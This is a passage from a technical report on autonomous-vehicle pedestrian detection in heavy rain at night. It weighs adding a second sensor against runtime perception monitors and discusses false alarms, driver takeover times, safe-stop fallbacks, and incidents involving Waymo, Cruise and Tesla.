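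Advocates of using only cameras point out that people drive mainly by sight, on roads built for it. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car sold, so the maker can collect training examples from millions of vehicles, including many from rainy nights. Musk has also argued that extra sensors reduce safety when they contradict the cameras, because the system then has to choose which to use. The K-Radar results support part of this argument, since conflicting inputs lowered accuracy, but there the camera was the unreliable sensor.

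Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before a car can operate with nobody at the wheel. According to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, his reasons are that cameras supply detailed colour, lidar maps the surroundings in three dimensions, and radar measures speed directly. Waymo also calls the gradual development of driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). The company bases its case on more than 200 million miles of driving (中财网, 2026, *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠*).

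Neither side's general evidence is conclusive. Waymo's mileage shows that a fleet with several kinds of sensor can operate without drivers, but it doesn't rule out a camera-only fleet doing the same. Lidar clearly leads in published benchmarks. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) reports that the top 67 detection methods on the nuScenes leaderboard all used lidar, and that the best camera-only method came 75th out of 338. But the benchmark rewards exact positions in three dimensions, which lidar measures directly, and a car may be able to brake in time with a rougher estimate. The comparison with human sight also has a weakness, because a system that matches human vision could share its failures on rainy nights.

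Cameras alone may be adequate for some weak slices but not others, and the team can use its own data to judge each one. If so many pedestrians leave no usable trace in the camera image that training cannot reach the target, a camera-only car would have to drive more slowly or stay off the road. If very few pedestrians leave no usable trace, better training might be enough, and a second sensor could add more false braking and expense than it is worth.

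### Cost, installation and retraining

The cost per collision prevented depends on the price of the sensor and the correlation between the sensors' misses. Suppose, for illustration, that the example fleet has 250 cars and equipping each one costs $3,000, including installation. Over five years, the $750,000 would prevent about 4.8 collisions in the slice if misses were independent, at roughly $160,000 each. With a correlation of 0.2, it would prevent about 2.6, at roughly $290,000 each. Cleaning, calibration and repairs would add to both costs.

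Installing sensors is much slower than updating software. Waymo sent its school-bus correction to about 3,000 vehicles in less than two weeks. A workshop that refits five cars a day would need 50 working days for the example fleet, and about three years for a fleet the size of the one in Waymo's flood recall. Before any refitting starts, engineers have to find a mounting position, supply power and data connections, and test the installation. A carmaker would also have to persuade private owners to bring their cars in. Until the work is finished, the team needs some other protection on rainy nights.

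The new sensor also starts without training data, because the fleet's old recordings do not contain its output. If the team equips 25 cars first, those cars will encounter only about 100 conflicts a year in heavy rain at night. Staged crossings are again the practical way to collect enough examples.

How much the team has to retrain depends on the type of fusion. Early fusion produces a new detector that needs testing in every slice, even if the training is limited. Park and colleagues kept the existing lidar and radar network fixed and trained only the camera branch, the fusion stage and the detection head. This generally worked at least as well as training everything together. Cao and colleagues adjusted less than 4% of the parameters of existing fusion detectors in two to three hours of GPU time. The larger model can also be slower. In Park and colleagues' main example, adding the camera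 and RAF increased the processing time per frame from about 187 to 239 milliseconds on a research computer. A car at 36 km/h travels about half a metre in the extra time.

Late fusion lets the team leave the camera detector unchanged, so that detector's earlier test results remain valid. The team still has to train the second detector, choose the merging rule and test the two together, because separate tests cannot measure how often both detectors miss the same person.

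## Adding a runtime perception monitor

A runtime monitor often needs no new hardware, so an operator can send it to a whole fleet as a software update. Unlike a second sensor, it cannot detect pedestrians the camera missed, and an alarm prevents a collision only if the vehicle still has time to slow down or otherwise respond.

### Four kinds of monitor

Engineers use the word "monitor" for several different checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes the first three kinds below and counts the fourth, consistency monitors, as part of the third. They are listed separately here because they don't need access to the model's internals.

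- An ODD monitor checks whether current conditions are still within the ODD.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the current input is unlike the training data.
- An error predictor, or "out-of-model-scope" monitor, estimates whether this particular model is likely to be wrong about this input.
- A consistency monitor checks whether the outputs fit physics, earlier frames and other sensors.

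These checks can give different results for the same scene, as four invented situations show.

| Situation | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Output correct? | Outputs consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy night; the detector never reports a person under a dark umbrella | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Low sun; the detector loses a person for one second | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An overturned truck, which the detector reports correctly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
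| Rain above the permitted limit; the detector finds everyone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The example fleet's weak slice is rainy nights. The ODD includes them, and the training set may contain thousands of similar images. If the detector never reports a person, no track breaks off and the camera's outputs look consistent. Of the four kinds of monitor, only an error predictor has a good chance of raising an alarm, unless the consistency monitor can compare the camera with another sensor.

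The overturned truck shows the opposite problem, an alarm about an input that the model handles well. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that developers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs rather than unusual inputs, since a model can also fail on familiar inputs.

### From a score to an alarm

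A typical monitor calculates a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. For an ODD monitor, the score can be a measured quantity divided by its limit. With the earlier limit of 8 mm of rain an hour, a reading of 6 mm gives a score of 0.75, which is below the alarm threshold of 1.

A common out-of-distribution monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The autoencoder learns to do this on the detector's training images, so it usually rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n original pixel values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ:

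score = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

To set the threshold, the team runs the autoencoder on ordinary images held out of training and picks, for example, the score that only 1% of them exceed. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so the autoencoder can rebuild a scene well even when the detector fails on it.

The obvious score for an error predictor is the detector's own confidence, but a missed pedestrian often has no box and therefore no confidence score to check. Neural networks can also be wrong with high confidence. One alternative is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the detector several times on the same image while randomly switching off some of its neurons. If p is the share of runs that report a person at a given spot, a simple measure of disagreement is

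score = 4 · p · (1 − p)

The score is 0 when all runs give the same result and 1 when they split evenly. If 7 of 20 runs detect a person, the score is 0.91, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 even if the normal run detected nobody. But if the drops on the lens hid the person completely, all 20 runs would probably miss them, so no alarm would sound. Twenty runs also take about 20 times as much computing as one. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that approximate methods of this kind are still either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical use.

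A team can instead train a second network to predict errors from the values in the detector's hidden layers. This needs only one run of the detector, but the training requires many examples of the detector's failures.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a consistency monitor for a simulated pedestrian detector. While anything the detector has classified as a pedestrian is within a 30-metre cone ahead of the car, the detector must report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. If confidence falls to 0.8 or below in 3 frames out of 20, only 85% of frames meet the requirement and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

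Yang and Wang tested the monitor in 100 simulated runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one run, glare made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged the failure because a tracked pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the cone. The monitor missed two failures in which the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, because no rule covered that.

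The result is encouraging, but it rests on only 31 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also identified failures by checking the detector against the same requirement that the monitor enforces, which favours the monitor. The monitor would probably do worse on pedestrians the detector never reports, because the monitor's rule starts from an object already classified as a pedestrian.

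### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A catch rate is not enough to compare monitors, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would catch everything. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. They start from two scores for what happens after each prediction. The safety return S is high if the vehicle stays out of danger, and the mission return M is high if it makes progress on its trip. Averaged over a representative test set, the measures are

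safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)

residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect detector − S with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the detector without a monitor. In the simplest scoring, S is 0 if the detector makes an error and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. For the 1,000 conflicts a year in heavy rain at night, a monitor that catches 8 of the 10 misses has a safety gain of 0.008 and a residual hazard of 0.002, which add up to the detector's miss rate of 0.01.

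This scoring treats all errors as equally dangerous and false alarms as harmless. But missing someone on the pavement is usually less serious than missing someone in the lane, and false braking can cause a rear-end collision. With a more realistic S, a monitor can have a negative safety gain, which means the vehicle would be safer without it.

Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to image classification, drone landing and automated driving. How well a monitor scored depended on how they defined the returns. When a team compares monitors from different publications, the differences it finds may therefore come from different assumptions about danger. Guerin and colleagues also warn that a result holds only for one model in one ODD, so the team has to retest the monitor whenever it retrains the detector.

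Results with these and similar measures have been modest. In the runway-detection experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*, an ODD monitor, an out-of-distribution monitor and an error predictor together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Ferreira and colleagues report that several monitors did poorly in their earlier benchmark despite good results in the original publications. They also cite a study in which tests on stored images missed safety violations that appeared when the whole system ran in simulation.

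Other researchers have adopted the measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to benchmark a monitor made of learned fuzzy rules, and likewise notes that false alarms reduce the availability of perception.

### When abstaining makes a weak slice worse

Many error predictors are a form of selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is low. This can be a problem for weak slices. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found that abstaining improved average accuracy on five image and text datasets but often widened the gap between groups, and even lowered accuracy for some groups.

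In an invented example, a classifier has to recognise people in 1,000 ordinary images and 100 images of people under dark umbrellas. It abstains when its confidence is below a fixed threshold.

| | Ordinary images | Umbrella images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate without abstaining | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Images on which it abstains | 190 | 35 | 225 |
| Errors among the remaining images | 10 of 810 | 45 of 65 | 55 of 875 |
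| Error rate among the remaining images | 1.2% | 69% | 6.3% |

The classifier's confidence is often low when it misclassifies an ordinary image, so abstaining removes most of those errors. On the umbrella images, its confidence is low more often when it is right than when it is wrong, so abstaining removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors. A team that looked only at the last column would conclude that the monitor works.

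When Jones and colleagues also trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before abstaining, abstaining helped all the groups. Later in 2021, Lee, Bu and colleagues proved in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* that abstaining improves every group's performance under a condition called sufficiency, which roughly means that a given score implies the same chance of error in every group. For the rain example, the team should measure the monitor's catch rate on rainy-night misses alone, and the monitor may need a separate threshold for the slice. Retraining the detector on the slice first could also make its confidence more useful.

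Some models learn to predict and to abstain in a single training process. Ferreira and colleagues see this as a practical drawback because any change to the monitor requires retraining the whole model. With a separate monitor, the team can change the threshold for rainy nights without changing the detector.

### Counting false alarms

Suppose the example team builds a monitor that catches 80% of misses and raises one false alarm per 100 hours of driving. The team can run it all the time or only in heavy rain at night.

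| Per year | Active only in heavy rain at night | Always active |
|---|---|---|
| Hours active | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misses caught | 8 | about 12 |
| False alarms | 200 | 10,000 |
| False alarms per miss caught | 25 | about 840 |

The monitor is equally accurate whether it is always active or active only in the slice. Keeping it always active produces far more false alarms per catch because misses are rare outside the slice. Over a year, it catches about 4 more misses but adds 9,800 false alarms, or about 2,500 for each extra catch.

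Whether 25 false alarms per catch is tolerable depends on what the vehicle does in response. If the response always worked, catching 8 misses would prevent 0.8 collisions a year and reduce the fleet's total from 1.49 to 0.69, the same as successful retraining. If the vehicle braked hard at every alarm, the monitor would cause more collisions than it prevented if more than 1 false alarm in 250 led to a rear-end collision. For the always-active monitor, the limit would be about 1 in 8,400. Rear-end collisions are usually less severe than hitting a pedestrian, so a team might accept more of them, but the limit for the always-active monitor would still be much stricter.

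Brief false alarms interrupt little service. At three minutes each, 200 false alarms a year take up 10 hours and 10,000 take up 500 hours, which is 0.05% of the fleet's driving. The weather rule that parked the fleet on rainy nights removed at least 1.8%. The team can therefore switch the monitor on in a wider range of conditions. If the monitor also ran during another 60,000 hours of lighter rain or wet roads, the fleet would have 600 more false alarms, which would take up 30 hours. Excluding those conditions would lose all 60,000 hours of service.

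One false alarm per 100 hours is hard to achieve with a monitor that scores every frame. At 10 frames a second, 100 hours contain 3.6 million frames. Researchers often report how many bad inputs a monitor rejects when it accepts 95% of good ones. At that setting it also rejects 5% of good frames, so a car that acted on every rejection would have a false alarm about every two seconds.

The usual remedy is to require several suspicious frames in a row. If each good frame had an independent 5% chance of rejection, a run of five rejections would start at about 1 frame in 3.2 million, close to the target. But rejections, like misses, are not independent from frame to frame, because a drop stays on the lens, so the team may need a much longer wait. At 36 km/h, the example car travels 20 metres during a two-second wait and needs another 15 metres to stop on a wet road. It would have to start collecting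 suspicious frames when the pedestrian was at least 35 metres away, which is outside the 30-metre cone in Yang and Wang's rule.

The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to test. The team can run the monitor on rainy nights without letting it affect the car, and count its alarms. About 300 hours without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours. The fleet drives that many hours in the slice in about six days on average. By comparison, Yang and Wang had no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated runs, which gives an upper limit of 3.6% per run. If each run lasted a minute, that limit would still allow about two false alarms an hour.

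The catch rate is much harder to test. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least 80%, the team needs 14 misses in a row that each trigger an alarm, the same number as for the second sensor, so it again has to rely on staged crossings. The team also needs to record when each alarm sounds, because an alarm that comes too late for the vehicle to brake in time should count as a failure.

### Building a monitor for a known slice

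Once the team has confirmed that heavy rain at night causes the misses, it can use a monitor that looks for those conditions directly, whereas a general monitor has to react to any way perception might fail. Ferreira and colleagues describe conventional image-processing methods that detect water drops in driving images. Such methods handle weather, lighting and sensor defects well but are poor at recognising unfamiliar objects, which doesn't matter for this slice.

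The monitor can also ignore errors that pose no danger. Ferreira and colleagues cite work on an obstacle detector whose errors mattered only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. In the rain example, the monitor could check only the part of the image where a pedestrian might enter the car's path. It would then raise an alarm for a small drop over the crossing but not for a larger one over the sky.

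The team could combine these ideas in a simple rule:

alarm = heavy rain AND sun below the horizon AND drops cover more than 5% of the car's path in the image

The 5% threshold is a placeholder. As with an ODD limit, the team would set the real value by plotting the miss rate, this time in staged crossings against the area covered. It could use a lower threshold on faster roads.

This rule takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it would miss a pedestrian the network fails to detect through a clean lens. If many of the misses are like this, the team needs an error predictor trained on rainy-night failures. Restricting the predictor to the slice reduces the range of examples it has to learn from, but may not allow a smaller computer, because the car still needs enough processing power for the nights when the monitor is on.

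Ferreira and colleagues call such region-specific monitors promising, but wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet explored them for machine learning. The case for them therefore rests more on arithmetic like the false-alarm calculation than on experiments. A monitor for one slice also gives no protection against the next weak slice, so the team could also run a general monitor that only stores suspicious recordings. Even 10,000 false alarms a year are manageable if they only add images to a folder for engineers to review, and some of those images may reveal a weak slice that nobody knew about.

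A narrow ODD can also make an out-of-distribution monitor more useful. When the ODD contains few kinds of scene, the training data can cover them more thoroughly, so an unfamiliar image is a better sign that something is wrong. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) combines a narrow ODD with such a monitor in a safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system built as a research demonstrator and run in a simulator. Radar detects an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data.

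An alarm in SMIRK stops the system from braking. That makes sense for driver assistance, where a person is still driving and braking for no reason is a serious hazard. It would be the wrong response in a robotaxi, where nobody else would brake for the pedestrian. SMIRK's approach also suits a condition excluded from the ODD better than a weak slice inside it. If the training images include many rainy nights, the autoencoder will treat them as normal. The team could train the autoencoder without them, but it would then raise an alarm on almost every rainy night, whether or not the detector was working.

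### Tesla's detection of degraded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based level 2 system, is a large public example of a monitor used on the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to recognise when conditions such as glare had impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD system on 17 October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, and gave its reasons in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track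 of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also announced a change to the cameras' image processing, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. That would improve perception itself and leave the monitor with less to detect. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars.

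The crashes show that the monitor sometimes fails, but they don't show how often. When a warning comes in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report, so a list of crashes leaves out most of the monitor's successes. It may also leave out some failures, since NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections, along with the thresholds. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, to alert the driver, and to disengage. The example team would need much the same figures for its own monitor.

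Several of NHTSA's questions to Tesla concern the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they caused, and to state whether those changes also affected correct detections. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also overlook a correct warning. The questions do not establish that Tesla made the system less safe.

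The case has limited relevance to heavy rain at night. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers conditions the car cannot clear, such as fog, dust and strong light. The agency notes that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness, but rain too heavy for the wipers could still fit the definition.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on unnecessary braking and driver alert design. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the investigation, and Tesla does not appear to have filed a recall over the alleged defect.

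## Handing over to a driver, a remote assistant or a safe stop

A runtime monitor or a system that recognises an ODD exit lowers risk only if the vehicle then does something safer. Suppose the example team's monitor catches 80% of the misses in heavy rain at night, and the response prevents the collision in 75% of those cases. This removes 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of the slice's risk, leaving 0.4 collisions a year. The earlier estimate of 0.2 for the same monitor holds only if the response always works.

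### Five responses

The times below are rough figures for gentle braking at 2 m/s², except for the driver's, which come from experiments.

| Response | Time needed | Perception it still depends on | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep wider margins | 2 to 5 seconds | The usual detector, at shorter range | Traffic behind may brake late or overtake |
| Driver takes over | About 3 seconds on average, over 10 for some | The system until the driver acts, then the driver's eyes | Hasty steering or braking |
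| Remote assistant advises | Seconds, or many minutes in a queue | The car's cameras and a data connection | A car standing in traffic; a wrong answer |
| Pull over | 10 seconds to minutes | Free space, the kerb, cyclists, anyone close to the car | A collision during the manoeuvre |
| Stop in lane | 5 to 14 seconds | The lane and the traffic behind | A rear-end collision; a blocked road |

Slowing down is the least disruptive response to a false alarm, since the car can speed up again a moment later. Going from 50 to 36 km/h takes about two seconds and shortens the example car's stopping distance on a wet road from 26 metres to 15. Passing parked cars at a greater distance also gives the detector more time to find someone stepping out, but neither measure helps a pedestrian whom the detector never finds.

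A remote assistant is too slow to help when a pedestrian is in the road, because a car at 36 km/h covers 100 metres in ten seconds. Remote help is more useful once the car has slowed or stopped. At Waymo, the assistants answer questions but do not drive the car. An assistant who sees the street through the car's cameras has trouble when drops cover the lens. Assistants can also misjudge a clear picture, as the worker in the January school bus case did.

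Pulling over relies more on perception than stopping in lane does, but it leaves the road clear. A team therefore has to know which parts of perception still work before choosing between the two stops. If the monitor raised an alarm because the camera is blind, the car shouldn't rely on that camera alone to find a gap at the kerb.

### The time budget

A response works only if the car can finish it before it reaches the danger:

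warning time > detection time + decision time + manoeuvre time

The warning time starts when the sensors could first recognise the condition. A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) that can first make out a fog bank 250 metres ahead has 9 seconds of warning. The car travels 42 metres while the monitor takes 1 second to collect consistent readings and the software takes another half a second to choose a response.

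Visibility in the fog is 50 metres. The car can stop within that distance from 20 m/s (72 km/h), according to the stopping-distance formula used earlier for the speed cap. The table compares slowing to that speed with the other responses. It assumes gentle braking, 5 seconds for a lane change and 30 seconds for a remote assistant to answer.

| Response | Time after the decision | Total distance | Finished before the fog? |
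|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 72 km/h | 3.9 s | 135 m | Yes |
| Stop in lane | 13.9 s | 235 m | Just |
| Change lanes, then stop on the shoulder | 18.9 s | 373 m | No |
| Give the driver 10 seconds at full speed | 10 s | 319 m | No |
| Wait for a remote answer at full speed | 30 s | 875 m | No |

Stopping in lane is feasible but may be the most dangerous choice. If the car recognised the fog only 150 metres ahead, it would stop 85 metres into the fog. A driver following at 100 km/h would see the stopped car from 50 metres away, travel 42 metres before braking, and hit it at about 94 km/h.

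Slowing first gives the other responses more time. The car reaches the fog 9.7 seconds after its decision instead of 7.5, so a driver has almost the full 10 seconds. If the driver hasn't reacted by then, the car can still stop within the distance it can see, provided its sensors work at 50 metres in fog. With only 100 metres of warning, the car would have to brake at 3.2 m/s² to reach the same speed in time, which is harder on the traffic behind.

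### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over or a critical event. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The slowest result came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, so a slow takeover may mean that the driver chose to look around first. Handheld devices and lack of practice matter more for safety. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were also a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, so owners who rarely get a request may be slower than practised participants.

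Later research suggests giving drivers much more than the average takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies they compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budgets allowed another 6 seconds. Drivers need this buffer because takeover time is measured only up to their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, when they may not yet understand what is happening. If the budget is very long, though, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

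Under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre. That is nearly four times the average takeover time and slightly more than the 8.65 seconds in Liang and colleagues' comparison. In one of their studies, at 100 km/h, drivers took 1.4 to 6.7 seconds to take over. All of them would have met the 10-second limit, but in the fog example the slowest would have had only 0.8 seconds left if the car had kept its speed.

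Ten seconds is still too short for some people. In another experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1 driver in 80 would need more than 10 seconds. This estimate is rough because the shape of the tail is an assumption.

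Zhang and colleagues also note that the reported means leave out participants who never reacted, and that nearly all the studies used simulators. They warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. A level 3 system therefore needs a fallback that works without the driver, and must keep driving safely during the 10 seconds, in the condition that led to the request.

### The Cruise pull-over

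A robotaxi caused serious harm by pulling over in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of the robotaxi, which was run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

According to Cruise's recall notice, the software mistook the crash for a side impact and moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. The company recalled 950 vehicles and changed how they respond after a crash. In this case, staying stopped in the lane would have been much safer than pulling over. A perception error can also make a fallback fail, because the car had to recognise the type of crash before it could choose the right response.

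After any possible contact with a person, the car should therefore stay where it is until someone confirms that nobody is underneath or beside it.

### The San Francisco power failure

Staying in the lane has also caused trouble. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before going.

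Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in requests caused a backlog that delayed some answers. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest.

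Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the total counts stops, and the filing's figures work out to about two per vehicle.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way, and a transit vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold.

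Most of the city's incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the company had suspended service, so ending passenger trips did not immediately clear the streets. SFMTA acknowledges that the robotaxis' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage, but the blocked ambulance and fire crews are direct evidence that a stationary car can endanger people elsewhere in the city.

The formula for pedestrian collisions leaves out the harm a stopped car can cause. A stopped car is in a minimal risk condition only if stopping lowers the risk, which depends on where it stops, who needs the road, and how soon it can leave. A two-minute stop may be harmless on a side street but serious in front of a fire station.

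### Flooded streets in November 2026

During a storm on the morning of 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street in San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that the car blocked one of the only passable lanes. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not navigate flooded streets.

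Stopping may still have been better for anyone inside than driving into the water. Firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city that morning. But the Oak Street car could have reduced the danger to others by stopping earlier, where traffic could pass.

One rider described spending an hour and a half in a Waymo car that pulled over more than ten times during a storm. The rider could not reach support and suspected that too many people were calling at once. Each stop may have been reasonable by itself, but together they left the rider without a way to finish the trip.

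Waymo reduced its operations before the storm and paused service shortly after 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Five days later, it paused Bay Area rides before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Removing cars in advance avoids having to find each one a safe place to stop on a flooded street, but passengers lose more trips.

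### Why a whole fleet can stop at once

Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a condition that one handles badly is likely to cause problems for others. A small team can deal with breakdowns such as flat tyres one by one because they occur at different times, but a storm or blackout can affect hundreds of cars within minutes. Such a common-cause failure can overload a remote team that copes well on an average day.

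Suppose 200 of the example fleet's cars are on the road, and each sends a help request once every two hours. Five assistants would normally receive about 100 requests an hour, and could answer 300 if each request took one minute.

In a blackout, each of the 200 cars needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The assistants still answer only 300 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about once every 40 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes and stands still for 30. At any moment, about 150 cars are blocking a lane or waiting at a junction.

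Doubling the staff to ten would reduce the number of stationary cars to about 100. Halving the number of requests would have the same effect, and a software change might achieve that sooner than hiring and training. Waymo took a similar approach after the power failure, introducing alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there need to request help less often. Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, so the cars have to make the right decision on their own more often.

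The same event can also cut the car's connection to the remote assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the December outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Adding staff would not help a car that cannot reach them, so the car needs a fallback that works offline, such as driving slowly to a stopping place it has already chosen.

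Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has enough remote operators. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA. After the power failure, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A useful test would have many cars need help at once, with some offline, and measure how long each stays in the road.

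The example fleet could have the same problem, since its 200 false alarms a year in heavy rain at night are an average. Two assistants could probably handle them if they came one at a time, but a cloudburst could cover most of the cameras at once and produce dozens of alarms in a few minutes. The team should therefore plan for the worst hour as well as the yearly total.

### The cost of needless stops in the rain example

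If each needless stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a collision, the 200 false alarms add 0.002 collisions a year, while an always-active monitor with 10,000 false alarms adds 0.1. The comparison between the two monitors can include these added collisions, again assuming that every correct alarm prevents the collision.

| Per year | Active only in heavy rain at night | Always active |
|---|---|---|
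| Pedestrian collisions prevented | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Collisions caused by needless stops | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Fleet total, down from 1.49 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The always-active monitor does better here, despite its 9,800 extra false alarms, but this changes if stopping is more dangerous. At 1 collision per 10,000 needless stops, the totals become 0.71 collisions for the monitor that runs only on rainy nights and 1.30 for the one that always runs. The totals are equal at about 1 collision per 25,000 needless stops. A car that stops in the lane of a fast, wet road could well exceed that rate, while one that pulls into an empty parking bay probably would not.

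The team could run the monitor all the time but have it stop the car only in heavy rain at night, and just slow the car outside that slice. This would keep some of the extra protection and avoid about 27 needless stops a day, any of which could block an ambulance even if nobody hit the car.

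## How standards and regulators treat each option

Authorities in the European Union and Japan approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts when it suspects a defect. Engineering standards such as ISO 21448 are voluntary, but authorities and courts can use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. All of these rules and standards constrain how the example team can deal with rainy nights, although most leave the choice of measure open.

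### The measures in ISO 21448

Clause 8 of ISO 21448:2022 covers changes that reduce a risk the developers have found. Its list of measures takes up only about four of the 181 pages in ISO's catalogue entry, under four headings:

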